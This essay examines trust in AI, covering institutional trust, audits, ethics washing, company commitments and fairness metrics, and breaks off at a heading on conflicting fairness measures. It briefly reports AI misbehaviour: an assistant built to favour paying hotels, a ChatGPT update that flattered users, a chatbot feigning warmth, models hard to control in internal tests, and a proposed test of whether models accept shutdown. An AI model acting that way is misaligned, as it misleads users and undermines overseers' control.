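Suppose the ranking tool puts a well-qualified woman near the bottom of the list because of a career break. If a tool can't betray anyone, saying "the algorithm rejected her" doesn't settle who is responsible. Hatherley argues that it would be misguided to blame an AI for a fatal misdiagnosis, so people look to the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. For the ranking tool, they would look to the software company that trained it and the hospital group that set its cut-off. Simion and Kelp can agree, since nothing in their account excuses a company whose product fails. The danger comes from using "trustworthy" loosely, which lets a company speak as if the product were answerable for its own results.

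The dispute has more effect on what a company should promise. Ryan and Hatherley would have it promise reliable AI. Dorsch and Deroy would add scores that tell users how reliable a system is, such as the F1 score, which combines how many of a system's selections are right with how many of the right cases it finds. For the ranking tool, the F1 score is

2 × suitable applicants selected ÷ (all applicants selected + all suitable applicants)

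and it runs from 0 to 1. Here it is for some invented results:

| | Suitable applicants | Applicants selected | Suitable and selected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Women | 40 | 20 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 64 | 0.71 |

A company could truthfully advertise only the 0.71, even though its tool finds 80% of the suitable men and 40% of the suitable women. A company that promises reliability therefore has to state for whom the tool is reliable. Dorsch and Deroy also limit their argument to systems whose outputs can be checked against a known right answer. That excludes much of hiring, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done.

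A company can also make promises about its own conduct, such as to tell customers before it replaces the underlying language model. It can literally keep or break these promises, so even the strictest critic would accept that a customer can trust it to keep them.

The dispute also affects whether bias in a product is a fault or a wrong. On the critics' view, a tool that marks women down has a fault, and any wrong lies in what people did. A company that saw an impact ratio of 0.70 and sold the tool anyway has wronged the applicants, but one that tested carefully and missed a bias nobody could then have detected may not have. Zanotti and colleagues would count the unfairness against the product in both cases, so the tool would need correcting even if nobody deserved blame. That judgement is more useful to the woman near the bottom of the list, who needs someone to read her CV whether or not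 anyone is guilty.

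## The view that people trust the institutions behind a product

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people who seem to trust an AI product are really trusting the companies, professions and public authorities that answer for it. On this view, people depend on AI products much as a patient depends on an anaesthetist. The patient usually knows nothing about the drug in the syringe and may never have met the anaesthetist, but does know that anaesthetists need a licence, that a regulator can take it away, and that the hospital has to answer for mistakes.

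This view is consistent with the claim that software cannot betray anyone, because it holds that people trust institutions, which can. The company that sells the ranking tool can break a promise, and so can the hospital group that uses it. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier.

Suppose two companies sell identical tools for ranking applicants. One has traded for twenty years, carries insurance against claims and names the manager who handles complaints. The other gives no address and could close tomorrow. A hospital group choosing between them has good reason to trust only the first, even though the code is the same. Someone who thinks trust attaches to products could reply that a company's record is only evidence about its product, including versions it hasn't released yet. That explains part of the difference, but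 an applicant wronged by the tool also needs someone to complain to or sue, which the code can't provide.

### Trust that outsiders can place well

O'Neill thinks organisations are wrong to aim for more trust. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust." People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she describes parents who made the opposite mistake by distrusting a vaccine and leaving their children at risk of measles.

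It is hard to know whom to trust because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are to succeed. We learn whether to trust a neighbour or a newsagent through repeated dealings, but few people deal with a software company often enough for that, so they need indirect evidence. A shopper who knows little about computers can still judge a brand, a specification and a guarantee. An audit is a more formal source of evidence, in which an expert examines an organisation and reports to people who can't do so themselves.

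O'Neill argues that such systems should give organisations a reason to behave well, by exposing and punishing bad conduct, and give non-experts evidence they can use. Many do only the first. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the doctor from legal claims but which many patients sign without understanding. Even if the doctor is trustworthy, the form doesn't help the patient see that. A job applicant who received a 200-page system card for the language model inside the ranking tool would be in the same position.

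Publishing more information is therefore not enough. O'Neill says in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her 2002 Reith Lectures, that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. She also distrusts performance indicators. For example, schools that need good results have a reason to choose an exam board that sets easier papers. The hospital group could similarly advance six more people from group B to bring its impact ratio to 0.80 without asking what had held group B back. O'Neill would prefer a judgement from independent people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence.

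In the 2009 lecture she also observes that reported trust fell over the same decades in which accountability grew stricter, and infers that something is wrong with stricter accountability as a remedy. This is weak evidence, partly because polls may not measure trust very well. As she pointed out in 2002, people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often keep using it even when they have alternatives.

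### Trust through authorities that can enforce rules

Most research on trust in AI assumes a user who examines a product, decides to accept the risk and then acts. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that this describes experts at best. Members of the public mostly don't choose the AI they are subject to, just as applicants don't choose the ranking tool.

Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can relate to AI only as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the rules that companies must follow and the bodies with the power and resources to enforce them, not to the companies themselves. If people see those rules and bodies working, they don't need to trust each product separately, and may not need to think about it at all.

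The paper draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens for three things that such an institution needs. The white coat is the paper's example, and the rest of the table extends the idea to the ranking tool.

| What people need to see | In medicine | For hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Signs with a settled meaning ("signification") | A white coat marks a doctor | A certificate means the same thing whoever issued it |
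| Norms that somebody upholds ("legitimation") | A regulator strikes off a dangerous doctor | A regulator announces that it has withdrawn a biased tool |
| Power to act ("domination") | The regulator can inspect a clinic | An auditor can demand the scores of rejected applicants |

Much of this was missing in 2021. Companies had published many statements of principle, but few explained how to apply the principles or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection covered most public concerns but were hard to enforce against AI. For example, an applicant whom the tool ranked 300th because of a career break gets the same rejection email as everyone else, so has no reason to consult a lawyer.

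Knowles and Richards therefore want companies to write documentation for outside auditors. They also want something like case law, a record of past decisions about which systems were trustworthy, so that regulators judge similar products consistently.

Knowles and Richards think that telling the public how an AI system works may reduce trust, because it suggests that ordinary people are expected to check it. They offer no experiment to support this. The claim is plausible for a patient who is told to read the chemistry of an anaesthetic, but less so for a rejected applicant, who may want to know the reason in order to contest it. Knowles and Richards do want people to be able to challenge decisions, but they think records of who approved a system, and why, would help more than a simplified account of its mathematics.

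O'Neill wants evidence that non-experts can assess, whereas Knowles and Richards want experts to assess it and tell everyone else the result. Both approaches require giving the public some information, so they differ less than they seem to. A job applicant can't judge a hiring tool's false positive rate but can understand that a regulator inspected forty such tools last year and banned three. Even that figure needs interpreting, since so few bans could mean that most of the tools are good or that the regulator isn't inspecting them carefully.

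They differ more over what happens when organisations seek trust. Knowles and Richards write that "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy." But Bernie Madoff sought and won investors' trust for decades while running a fraud. Knowles and Richards could answer that he never earned it, but then their claim depends on someone competent checking whether trust is deserved.

### The AI system as part of an organisation

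In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock propose that an AI system is a complex system distributed across an institution. For the ranking tool, that would include the software, the recruiter, the cut-off score and whoever reads complaints. They limit their proposal to decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit, such as a job, or some harm.

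On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and gives the public evidence of both. Suppose an applicant was out of work for two years while being treated for cancer. A program that counts months of employment can't respond to the reason for the gap, but the hospital group's system can if the application form has a space to explain gaps and a recruiter has the authority to act on the explanation.

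The view that people trust the institutions behind a product is meant to solve a problem in the philosophical debate about trust. If only full moral agents can be trustworthy, "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, but if reliability is enough, the phrase means no more than "reliable AI". An institution can respond to moral reasons without being a person. The view also explains why meeting a list of requirements would make a system worthy of trust, which such lists usually leave unexplained.

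A software company therefore can't sell trustworthy AI as a standalone product, because the same tool might belong to a trustworthy system in one hospital group and an untrustworthy one in another. Knowles and Richards similarly point out that people can sometimes compensate for a biased component, and that a component without faults doesn't guarantee a good system. Ryan, who thinks only people and organisations can be trusted, could fairly say that this is trust in the hospital group under another name. But an auditor using the wider definition would at least look at the recruiter's workload as well as the code.

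### Assistants and the companies that make them

Ranking tools serve employers. AI assistants, which carry out tasks such as booking a holiday, are supposed to serve the person using them, and this makes the company's motives easier to overlook. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users need to judge both the assistant and its developer, and to ask of each whether it is competent and whether it is aligned with their interests. (The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants.) For a holiday booking, that makes four questions:

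| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant** | Does it book the right dates? | Does it choose hotels the user would like? |
| **The developer** | Can the company build and test it properly? | Does the company put users ahead of hotels that pay it? |

In one example, a user thinks of an AI assistant as a friend who knows what they like, but the company behind it has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant books the right dates every time, so it would pass an accuracy test.

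Manzini and colleagues borrow a distinction between trust and confidence. A hospital patient may know nothing about the staff's motives but can still have confidence in them because of professional norms, certificates and the law. The researchers suggest that people should rely more on such assurances than on trust when the other party may have interests of its own.

People who hold this view want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside bodies, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Engineers can't foresee every use of a product, so the company needs to monitor it after release. The company has commercial reasons to overlook problems, so outsiders need to check its monitoring. Outsiders also need to settle who is responsible for what. For example, if a tool for ranking job applicants runs on another company's language model, the model's maker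 may never have considered hiring, while the company that makes the tool can't see inside the model.

In *Can We Build Trustworthy AI?*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) are less hopeful about companies. They think ownership by large technology firms is a conflict of interest "that destroys trust", and they want assistants that run on users' devices or on services that users control. This might work for planning holidays, but it can't help job applicants, because an employer won't give them control of its screening software.

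### Claims, auditors and courts

If trust belongs to institutions, organisations that want to deserve it need to do more than build software. They can start with the claims they make. Manzini and colleagues take up a 2020 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough that someone could show them to be false. For example, an organisation could replace "We take fairness seriously", which is too vague to disprove, with "Between January and June, no group of more than 100 applicants had an impact ratio below 0.86, and these researchers hold the data". Anyone who doubted the second claim would know whom to ask for the evidence.

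Few applicants would ask, so somebody has to check for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Examining practices matters because a test of one model is weak evidence of what a company will do with the next. Contributors to the proposal include people at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and at the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but some of their employers would gain from a larger market for it, which is a reason for somebody else to decide what an audit must cover.

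The US government has begun to ask for such audits. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set January dates for board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a date.

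By the standards of Knowles and Richards, this is a start, but it lacks what matters most to them, an authority that can punish. The schedule is also awkward, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due. Laux and colleagues worried that European assessors may want to please the developers that pay them, and the same worry arises here because the companies hire their own auditors. These auditors will examine the safety of general models, so a hospital group that wants to know whether its ranking tool is fair to women will need a different audit, like the one New York City already requires for some hiring tools.

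An audit also depends on which records the auditor can see. If the software company provides only its own reports, the auditor can check whether they are consistent with each other. To find bias, the auditor would need the scores of rejected applicants, the cut-off the hospital group used, and the dates on which the language model changed.

Liability gives a company its own reason to look for faults. Knowles and Richards think lawsuits would also help to establish norms, because other companies can learn the limits from each judgment. But liability works badly when victims don't know they have been harmed. Like a fine, an award has to be large enough to make up for the cases that nobody catches. If correcting a biased tool would cost £200,000, and there is a 5% chance that anyone finds out and wins in court, a company that cared only about money would correct the tool only if the award would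 be above £4 million. If an audit raised the chance to 50%, an award above £400,000 would be enough.

### Binding the owners

A company can also limit what its owners can demand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose no money if the board delayed a profitable product because it was unsafe.

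Electing directors gives the trustees indirect control, because the directors and managers still decide what to release. Outsiders also have to rely on the trustees and the people they choose, who can be mistaken or stubborn even if they own no stock.

O'Neill's test suggests that outsiders could judge such a body better if they had a record of when the trustees used their power and what happened next. From a description of the trust, a customer learns only who is supposed to restrain the company.

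### Trust as a relationship

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) challenge this programme of certificates, audits and structures. They argue that trust exists in relationships between people, which AI now mediates, and that an organisation can't add it to a system. The hospital group still has a relationship with the applicants it screens with software, and the software company has a less direct one, so both owe the applicants honesty and respect.

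The account draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that holds that people are persons through their relationships with others. It implies that trust takes time and that standards or audits alone can't produce it. It also implies that distrust may be reasonable even when a product complies with every rule. For example, someone whom employers have turned away for years because of their race has good reason to distrust a new screening tool, and a leaflet about the tool's certificate doesn't address that reason.

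Amugongo and colleagues describe how a team might develop software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help set its goals, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without delays in treatment. They would also help choose the data and the measures of success, including whether too many alerts wear doctors out. If an update made the advice worse, the developers would restore the previous version. A committee representing everyone involved would keep reviewing the results.

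This case is imagined, so it is not evidence that the method works. The method also suits some products better than others. A clinic may see the same patients for twenty years, but most applicants deal with the hospital group only once. The hospital group could still ask disability organisations and its own junior staff to help choose the cut-off and read the audit. It would then have to decide who speaks for applicants, which is difficult because the applicants the tool treats worst are the ones it has screened out.

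### Who checks the checkers

An applicant who couldn't judge the ranking tool now has to judge an auditor, and perhaps the auditor's regulator. The view seems to move the problem without solving it. O'Neill raises this herself in the Reith Lectures, where she says that auditors examine accounts, "but are they trustworthy?" She thinks the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, because every guarantee eventually rests on trust in somebody.

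She doesn't treat this as a reason to give up, since trust is only needed where there are no guarantees. It is also easier to judge one regulator over twenty years than hundreds of products that change every few months. A newspaper can follow a regulator's record, and voters can complain about it.

Several auditors are better than one if they work independently. Suppose an auditor misses a serious bias 30% of the time, and a university team testing the same tool also misses it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if both work from a file prepared by the software company that leaves out rejected applicants, they are likely to miss the same bias. Whether auditors have their own evidence and are paid by different organizations matters more than how many there are.

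Defenders of the view can also point to older fields. Manzini and colleagues' hospital patient has confidence in strangers because medicine has had time to develop its norms and sanctions. Financial audit is a harder case because auditors have failed badly, as they did at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. But O'Neill, speaking in 2009 just after the banking crisis, saw little demand to abolish financial audit rather than reform it. That suggests checking can survive serious failures, though the investors who relied on those audits lost their money.

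Manzini and colleagues say that AI lacks the settled standards and norms of more established sectors, so companies sometimes develop their internal checks by trial and error, without clear evidence that the checks work. The comparison with medicine supports the hope that AI auditors could come to deserve trust, but it gives a hospital group no reason to trust a recently hired auditor now.

Duenser and Douglas note that people may give an organisation less credit for good conduct when they think rules forced it. A hospital group that publishes its impact ratios because the law requires it may therefore gain little trust. This doesn't harm applicants as long as the figures are accurate and somebody acts on them.

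## The view that seeking trust is the wrong aim

An organisation can treat people well without winning their trust, so some critics think it should work on deserving trust and stop trying to produce it. O'Neill wants the public to place its trust well, but these critics would drop trust as a goal altogether, and some would encourage distrust.

### Three reasons not to aim for trust

The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti, who helped defend the word "trustworthy" in *Keep trusting*, argues in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* that responsible design should not aim for actual trust. One reason is that trust depends on many things unrelated to how good a system is. A recruiter may trust the ranking tool because a colleague likes it, or because it happened to agree with them on the first morning. If the software company sets a target for trust, it can meet that target through accidents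 like these.

Zanotti also argues that some common ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable and hardly compatible with trustworthy AI. Suppose the company gives an interviewing chatbot a human first name and has it tell every applicant that it is excited to meet them. Applicants may relax and say more, but the company has used a small deception to win trust in a product it advertises as honest. Kara complains more broadly that people often ask how to make users want to trust a system, when they should ask whether users ought to trust it.

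Finally, people who trust a system may stop monitoring it, and Zanotti thinks the risks of many systems are considerable and largely unknown. Lee and See could accept Zanotti's first two points, since they never wanted more trust for its own sake. This third point is harder for them to accept because when a provider replaces the language model inside the ranking tool, nobody yet knows the error rate that a recruiter's trust should match.

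An obvious risk of not seeking trust is that patients may refuse an accurate cancer test because they don't trust it, as Kelp and Simion feared. Under Zanotti's position, a hospital could still publish the test's error rates or explain them, but it couldn't count a rise in trust as success. It could instead count how many cancers it found early and how many mistakes its doctors caught.

### Distrust of a system that works

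Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust can be the right response even to a system that meets every requirement. In their example, a health insurer raises people's premiums or refuses them cover based on a program that estimates their risk of various illnesses. Independent agencies have certified the program, but a customer may still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer makes money if the program overestimates risks. The customer also can't see how it works, and may think that no machine should make such a decision.

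The example mixes several complaints, and a regulator could address some of them by comparing the predicted illnesses with the actual ones and publishing the result. Paaßen and colleagues say the distrust may be justified even if the insurer doesn't overcharge. That seems too strong once customers know it doesn't. But if a family doctor used the same program, with the same accuracy, to decide whom to invite for a free check-up, most patients would be glad. The difference is whose interests the score serves, and no improvement to the software would change that for the insurer's customers.

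The ranking tool is somewhere between the insurer and the doctor. Applicants and the hospital group both want suitable people to get the jobs, but overlooking a good candidate harms that candidate far more than it harms the hospital group.

Paaßen and colleagues explain the difference with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A risk is damage that may follow from your own decision, while a danger comes from outside. Once a society has umbrellas, anyone who leaves home without one takes a risk of getting wet. The hospital group takes a risk when it buys the ranking tool, but for applicants the tool is a danger, because they had no part in the decision. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his account it makes no sense to expect applicants to trust the tool, though they can criticise the arrangements around it.

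A person can trust an AI system in some respects and distrust it in others. A recruiter might trust the ranking tool to find nursing qualifications but distrust its scores for "communication skills". Peters (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argued that researchers should assess trust and distrust separately, because a healthy amount of distrust helps prevent both overtrust and the neglect of useful systems. Paaßen and colleagues add that human overseers need some distrust to do their job, since they have to expect failures before they can catch them.

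Paaßen and colleagues themselves raise several good objections to encouraging distrust. Psychologists have found that people in a distrustful frame of mind notice misinformation more readily, but also reject more true information. Distrust also needs a basis. A doctor can doubt an AI diagnosis because they trust their own experience of the disease, but a job applicant who gets only a rejection email has nothing comparable to rely on. Even people with good reasons for distrust may be unable to act on them, because their employer or the welfare office requires them to use the system.

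As Paaßen and colleagues say, discriminatory effects are "centrally caused, yet individually felt", so somebody has to collect many people's experiences before a pattern appears. They accept that institutions and regulators may have to do what individuals can't. Healthy distrust gives people a reason to demand the outside checks that O'Neill and others want, but it doesn't replace them. Paaßen and colleagues answer the complaint that healthy distrust would slow useful technology by arguing that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies some delay.

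### A word that covers everything good

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies. The guidelines tied trustworthiness to transparency, safety, privacy and fairness, but also to economic growth, the environment and the good of humanity. No single principle appeared in all of them as what makes AI trustworthy. Reinhardt concludes that the word is becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good, and therefore a buzzword that researchers can't use.

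Zanotti and colleagues defended the word because it covers more than accuracy. Reinhardt found that it has no agreed limit, and few of the guidelines consider what to do when the qualities it covers conflict. Four years later, *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) found that there was still no agreed definition and attributed this to the different worldviews of the people who use the term.

The guidelines also treated trust almost entirely as a means to an end. Australia's, for example, called citizens' trust important for achieving the benefits of AI. The guidelines described trust as something to build, gain, increase and maintain, as if an organisation could create it alone, and only a few warned against blind or excessive trust. Reinhardt objects that trust has to be granted by the person whose trust is sought, who can also withdraw it. The guidelines seldom mentioned who had developed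 a system or whose data had trained it, which an applicant from a minority group might reasonably want to know before trusting it.

A vague word also helps a company with something to hide, because if "trustworthy" can mean almost anything, nobody can show that a product isn't trustworthy.

### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, the member of the EU expert group who called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, also accused the industry of ethics washing. In slides for the European Parliament, he defined this as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). In a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called such debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

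Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group had 52 members, 23 of them from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry's share to half, and four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed a number of these, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatic facial recognition, and AI that conceals what it is. Industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the final guidelines contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable".

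The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it had stopped discussing laws the previous November for fear of finishing the guidelines late. In this case the work on ethics delayed the work on law, whether or not anyone planned it.

Pressure on the guidelines came from academics as well as industry. A section on the long-term dangers of very intelligent AI shrank to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group over it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some unsuccessful drafts, shared his disappointment. Both men still thought the guidelines had value. Metzinger called them the best in the world on the subject and wanted universities to take over the next stage.

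Later events count partly against him. The guidelines inspired the first draft of the AI Act, and at least three of the red lines he and Bergmann proposed are now in that law in some form. The Act bans social scoring, limits the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but it does not cover military uses. If companies hoped talk of ethics would prevent regulation in Europe, they failed. They may have delayed it, but the effect of the ethics debate is hard to separate from the usual slowness of European legislation.

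### The reply that ethics is more than a cover

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies engage in ethics washing but thinks many critics have overreacted with "ethics bashing". These critics see a company's powerless ethics board and conclude that ethics itself is a communications strategy. They may also treat moral philosophy as a rival to political organising, or dismiss it as ivory-tower theory. Bietti argues that ethics is a way of inquiring into what people ought to do and doesn't require any particular board or policy. This inquiry can lead people to conclude that a company should not regulate itself.

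This seems right, and the critics rely on it, since someone who calls a company's ethics programme a sham is making a moral judgement. But Bietti's defence of moral inquiry leaves open whether a particular company's ethics staff can change anything.

Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, adds that attacking superficial labels can let the rest of us avoid responsibility for the values that AI systems reproduce. The ranking tool learned its preference for men from the hospital group's own managers. Those managers could accuse the software company of ethics washing, perhaps fairly, and carry on hiring as before.

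### What ethics staff say happens inside companies

The charge of ethics washing assumes that companies don't keep their commitments when doing so requires a sacrifice. Ethics workers inside these companies are well placed to see whether this is true. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies.

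Product teams were seldom openly hostile to the interviewees. They said they were happy to help, and then said they had to get to launch. Ethics workers often saw a product only after the model had finished training, when a serious change would delay its release, and they had no authority to insist on one. One former worker said that no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a colleague's launch. A director at another company, which academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

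Companies rewarded staff for measurable results such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to produce comparable figures. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics workers who relied on personal persuasion had to start again after each reorganisation. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product".

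Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, a mismatch among an organisation's public policy, daily practice and results. The workers did sometimes get products changed, so Ali and colleagues reject ethics washing as too simple an explanation. The workers' success depended heavily on who happened to be on the product team.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. One of the four researchers worked at Google, which could have influenced the study in the other direction. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out, but it doesn't show how many recommendations each auditor had made.

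Most of this describes companies in 2022 or earlier, and practice has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. In the early studies, fairness testing was usually something a motivated employee did unasked, and some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, regular tests and checks on the data at the start of a project. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets, which is close to what Ali and colleagues' interviewees had wanted.

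A few studies of regulated fields, including human resources, found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. A hospital group could truthfully tell applicants that its policy requires a bias test, even if nobody on the staff knows how to run one.

Five of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft. The larger weakness is that 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence comes from employees describing their own work. This evidence shows that ethics work has become more routine, but not what happens when a test result threatens a launch.

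### Commitments that gave way

Companies' public decisions are better evidence on that point, and several companies have cut or dissolved the teams they had set up. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation, as Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues note. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023, and Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year.

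Work may continue after a company closes the team responsible for it. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta moved most of the staff to other AI teams. OpenAI is the clearer case because its promise included a number. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share.

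Companies have also rewritten their principles. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping on its own would not help if its competitors continued. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a pledge to stop matters most when competitors are ready to continue.

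Openness has followed a similar course. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models.

| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. The researchers had added companies and changed some of the questions, so the drop doesn't reflect changes in the companies' conduct alone. IBM's score suggests that the others could disclose much more, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, and openness may help its sales.

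### Products that companies changed or withdrew

Companies have given things up, including products used in hiring, but in each case the company also had a reason that had little to do with ethics.

| What the company did | Another reason it had |
|---|---|
| Amazon abandoned the hiring system that marked down CVs containing "women's" | The system also recommended unqualified people |
| HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews, as it announced in January 2021 | A privacy group had complained to the US trade regulator, and HireVue said the analysis no longer added much |
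| OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users | Users were mocking it in public |
| OpenAI delayed a model in July 2025 for more safety tests, and released it in August | Anyone could download the model, so the company could not recall it |

A case like this is weak evidence about motive, because a company that cared only about its reputation would often have done the same. Suppose you think it equally likely that HireVue cares about applicants and that it cares only about its image. Suppose also that a company that cares about applicants would drop a controversial, nearly useless feature 90% of the time, and a company that cares only about its image would do so 80% of the time. When HireVue drops the feature, the probability that it cares about applicants rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

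Now suppose the feature had been HireVue's most profitable, so that a caring company would drop it 60% of the time and an uncaring one only 10%. Dropping it would then raise the chance that the company cares to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a decision that costs a company more money is better evidence of whether it cares.

Applicants gained from HireVue's decision whatever its motive. Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do next time, when the fair choice may be unprofitable. The motives behind the broken commitments are also unclear, since a company that drops a pledge may have made it sincerely and then changed its mind or come under pressure it hadn't expected. So the record supports the premise that companies often abandon voluntary commitments under pressure, but not Metzinger's stronger claim that they made them in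 order to delay regulation.

### Commitments specific enough to check

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Outsiders with access to a model could test both requirements. They could order it to stop halfway through some jobs, give it others that it can finish only with a password it isn't allowed to use, and count how often it complies.

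Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. So far the company has committed to very little, but critics can compare the draft with the final version, and later with the models.

Critics who simply count broken promises will be hardest on the companies that made specific ones, because only those promises can be checked. Anyone could see when Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue, but a promise to "take fairness seriously" is too vague for anyone to prove broken. Counting this way therefore gives other companies a reason to avoid specific commitments.

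The most expensive test so far may be close. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been hard to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If either company withheld a finished model while a competitor sold one just as capable, it would give up a great deal of money, which would be much stronger evidence than anything in the table. Outsiders would still need to know how the company was using the model itself because, as Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

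## Whether bias can be defined well enough to be removed

The view that trust can be built into a product by meeting requirements depends on having requirements the product can pass or fail. "Free of bias" is such a requirement only after somebody chooses how to measure bias. Bias in a tool that ranks job applicants can reasonably be measured in several ways, and the tool usually can't satisfy all of them. For a chatbot that discusses politics, people disagree about what an unbiased answer would look like.

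### Three measures of fairness

Suppose the hospital group sets the ranking tool to reject applicants who seem unsuitable for its office jobs. The software company could promise any of these:

- Equal selection rates: the tool lets through the same share of applicants from each group. The impact ratio shows how far a tool falls short of this.
- Equal error rates: the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of suitable applicants it rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it lets through. ("Positive" means rejected here, because the trait the tool looks for is unsuitability.)
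- Equal precision: of the people the tool rejects, the same share in each group really are unsuitable.

An applicant who could do the job has the most reason to care about the false positive rate, which here is the share of qualified applicants who are rejected. A recruiter may care more about precision, the share of rejected applicants who are unqualified, because a rejection is weaker evidence that someone can't do the job if they belong to a group with lower precision.

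### Why the measures conflict

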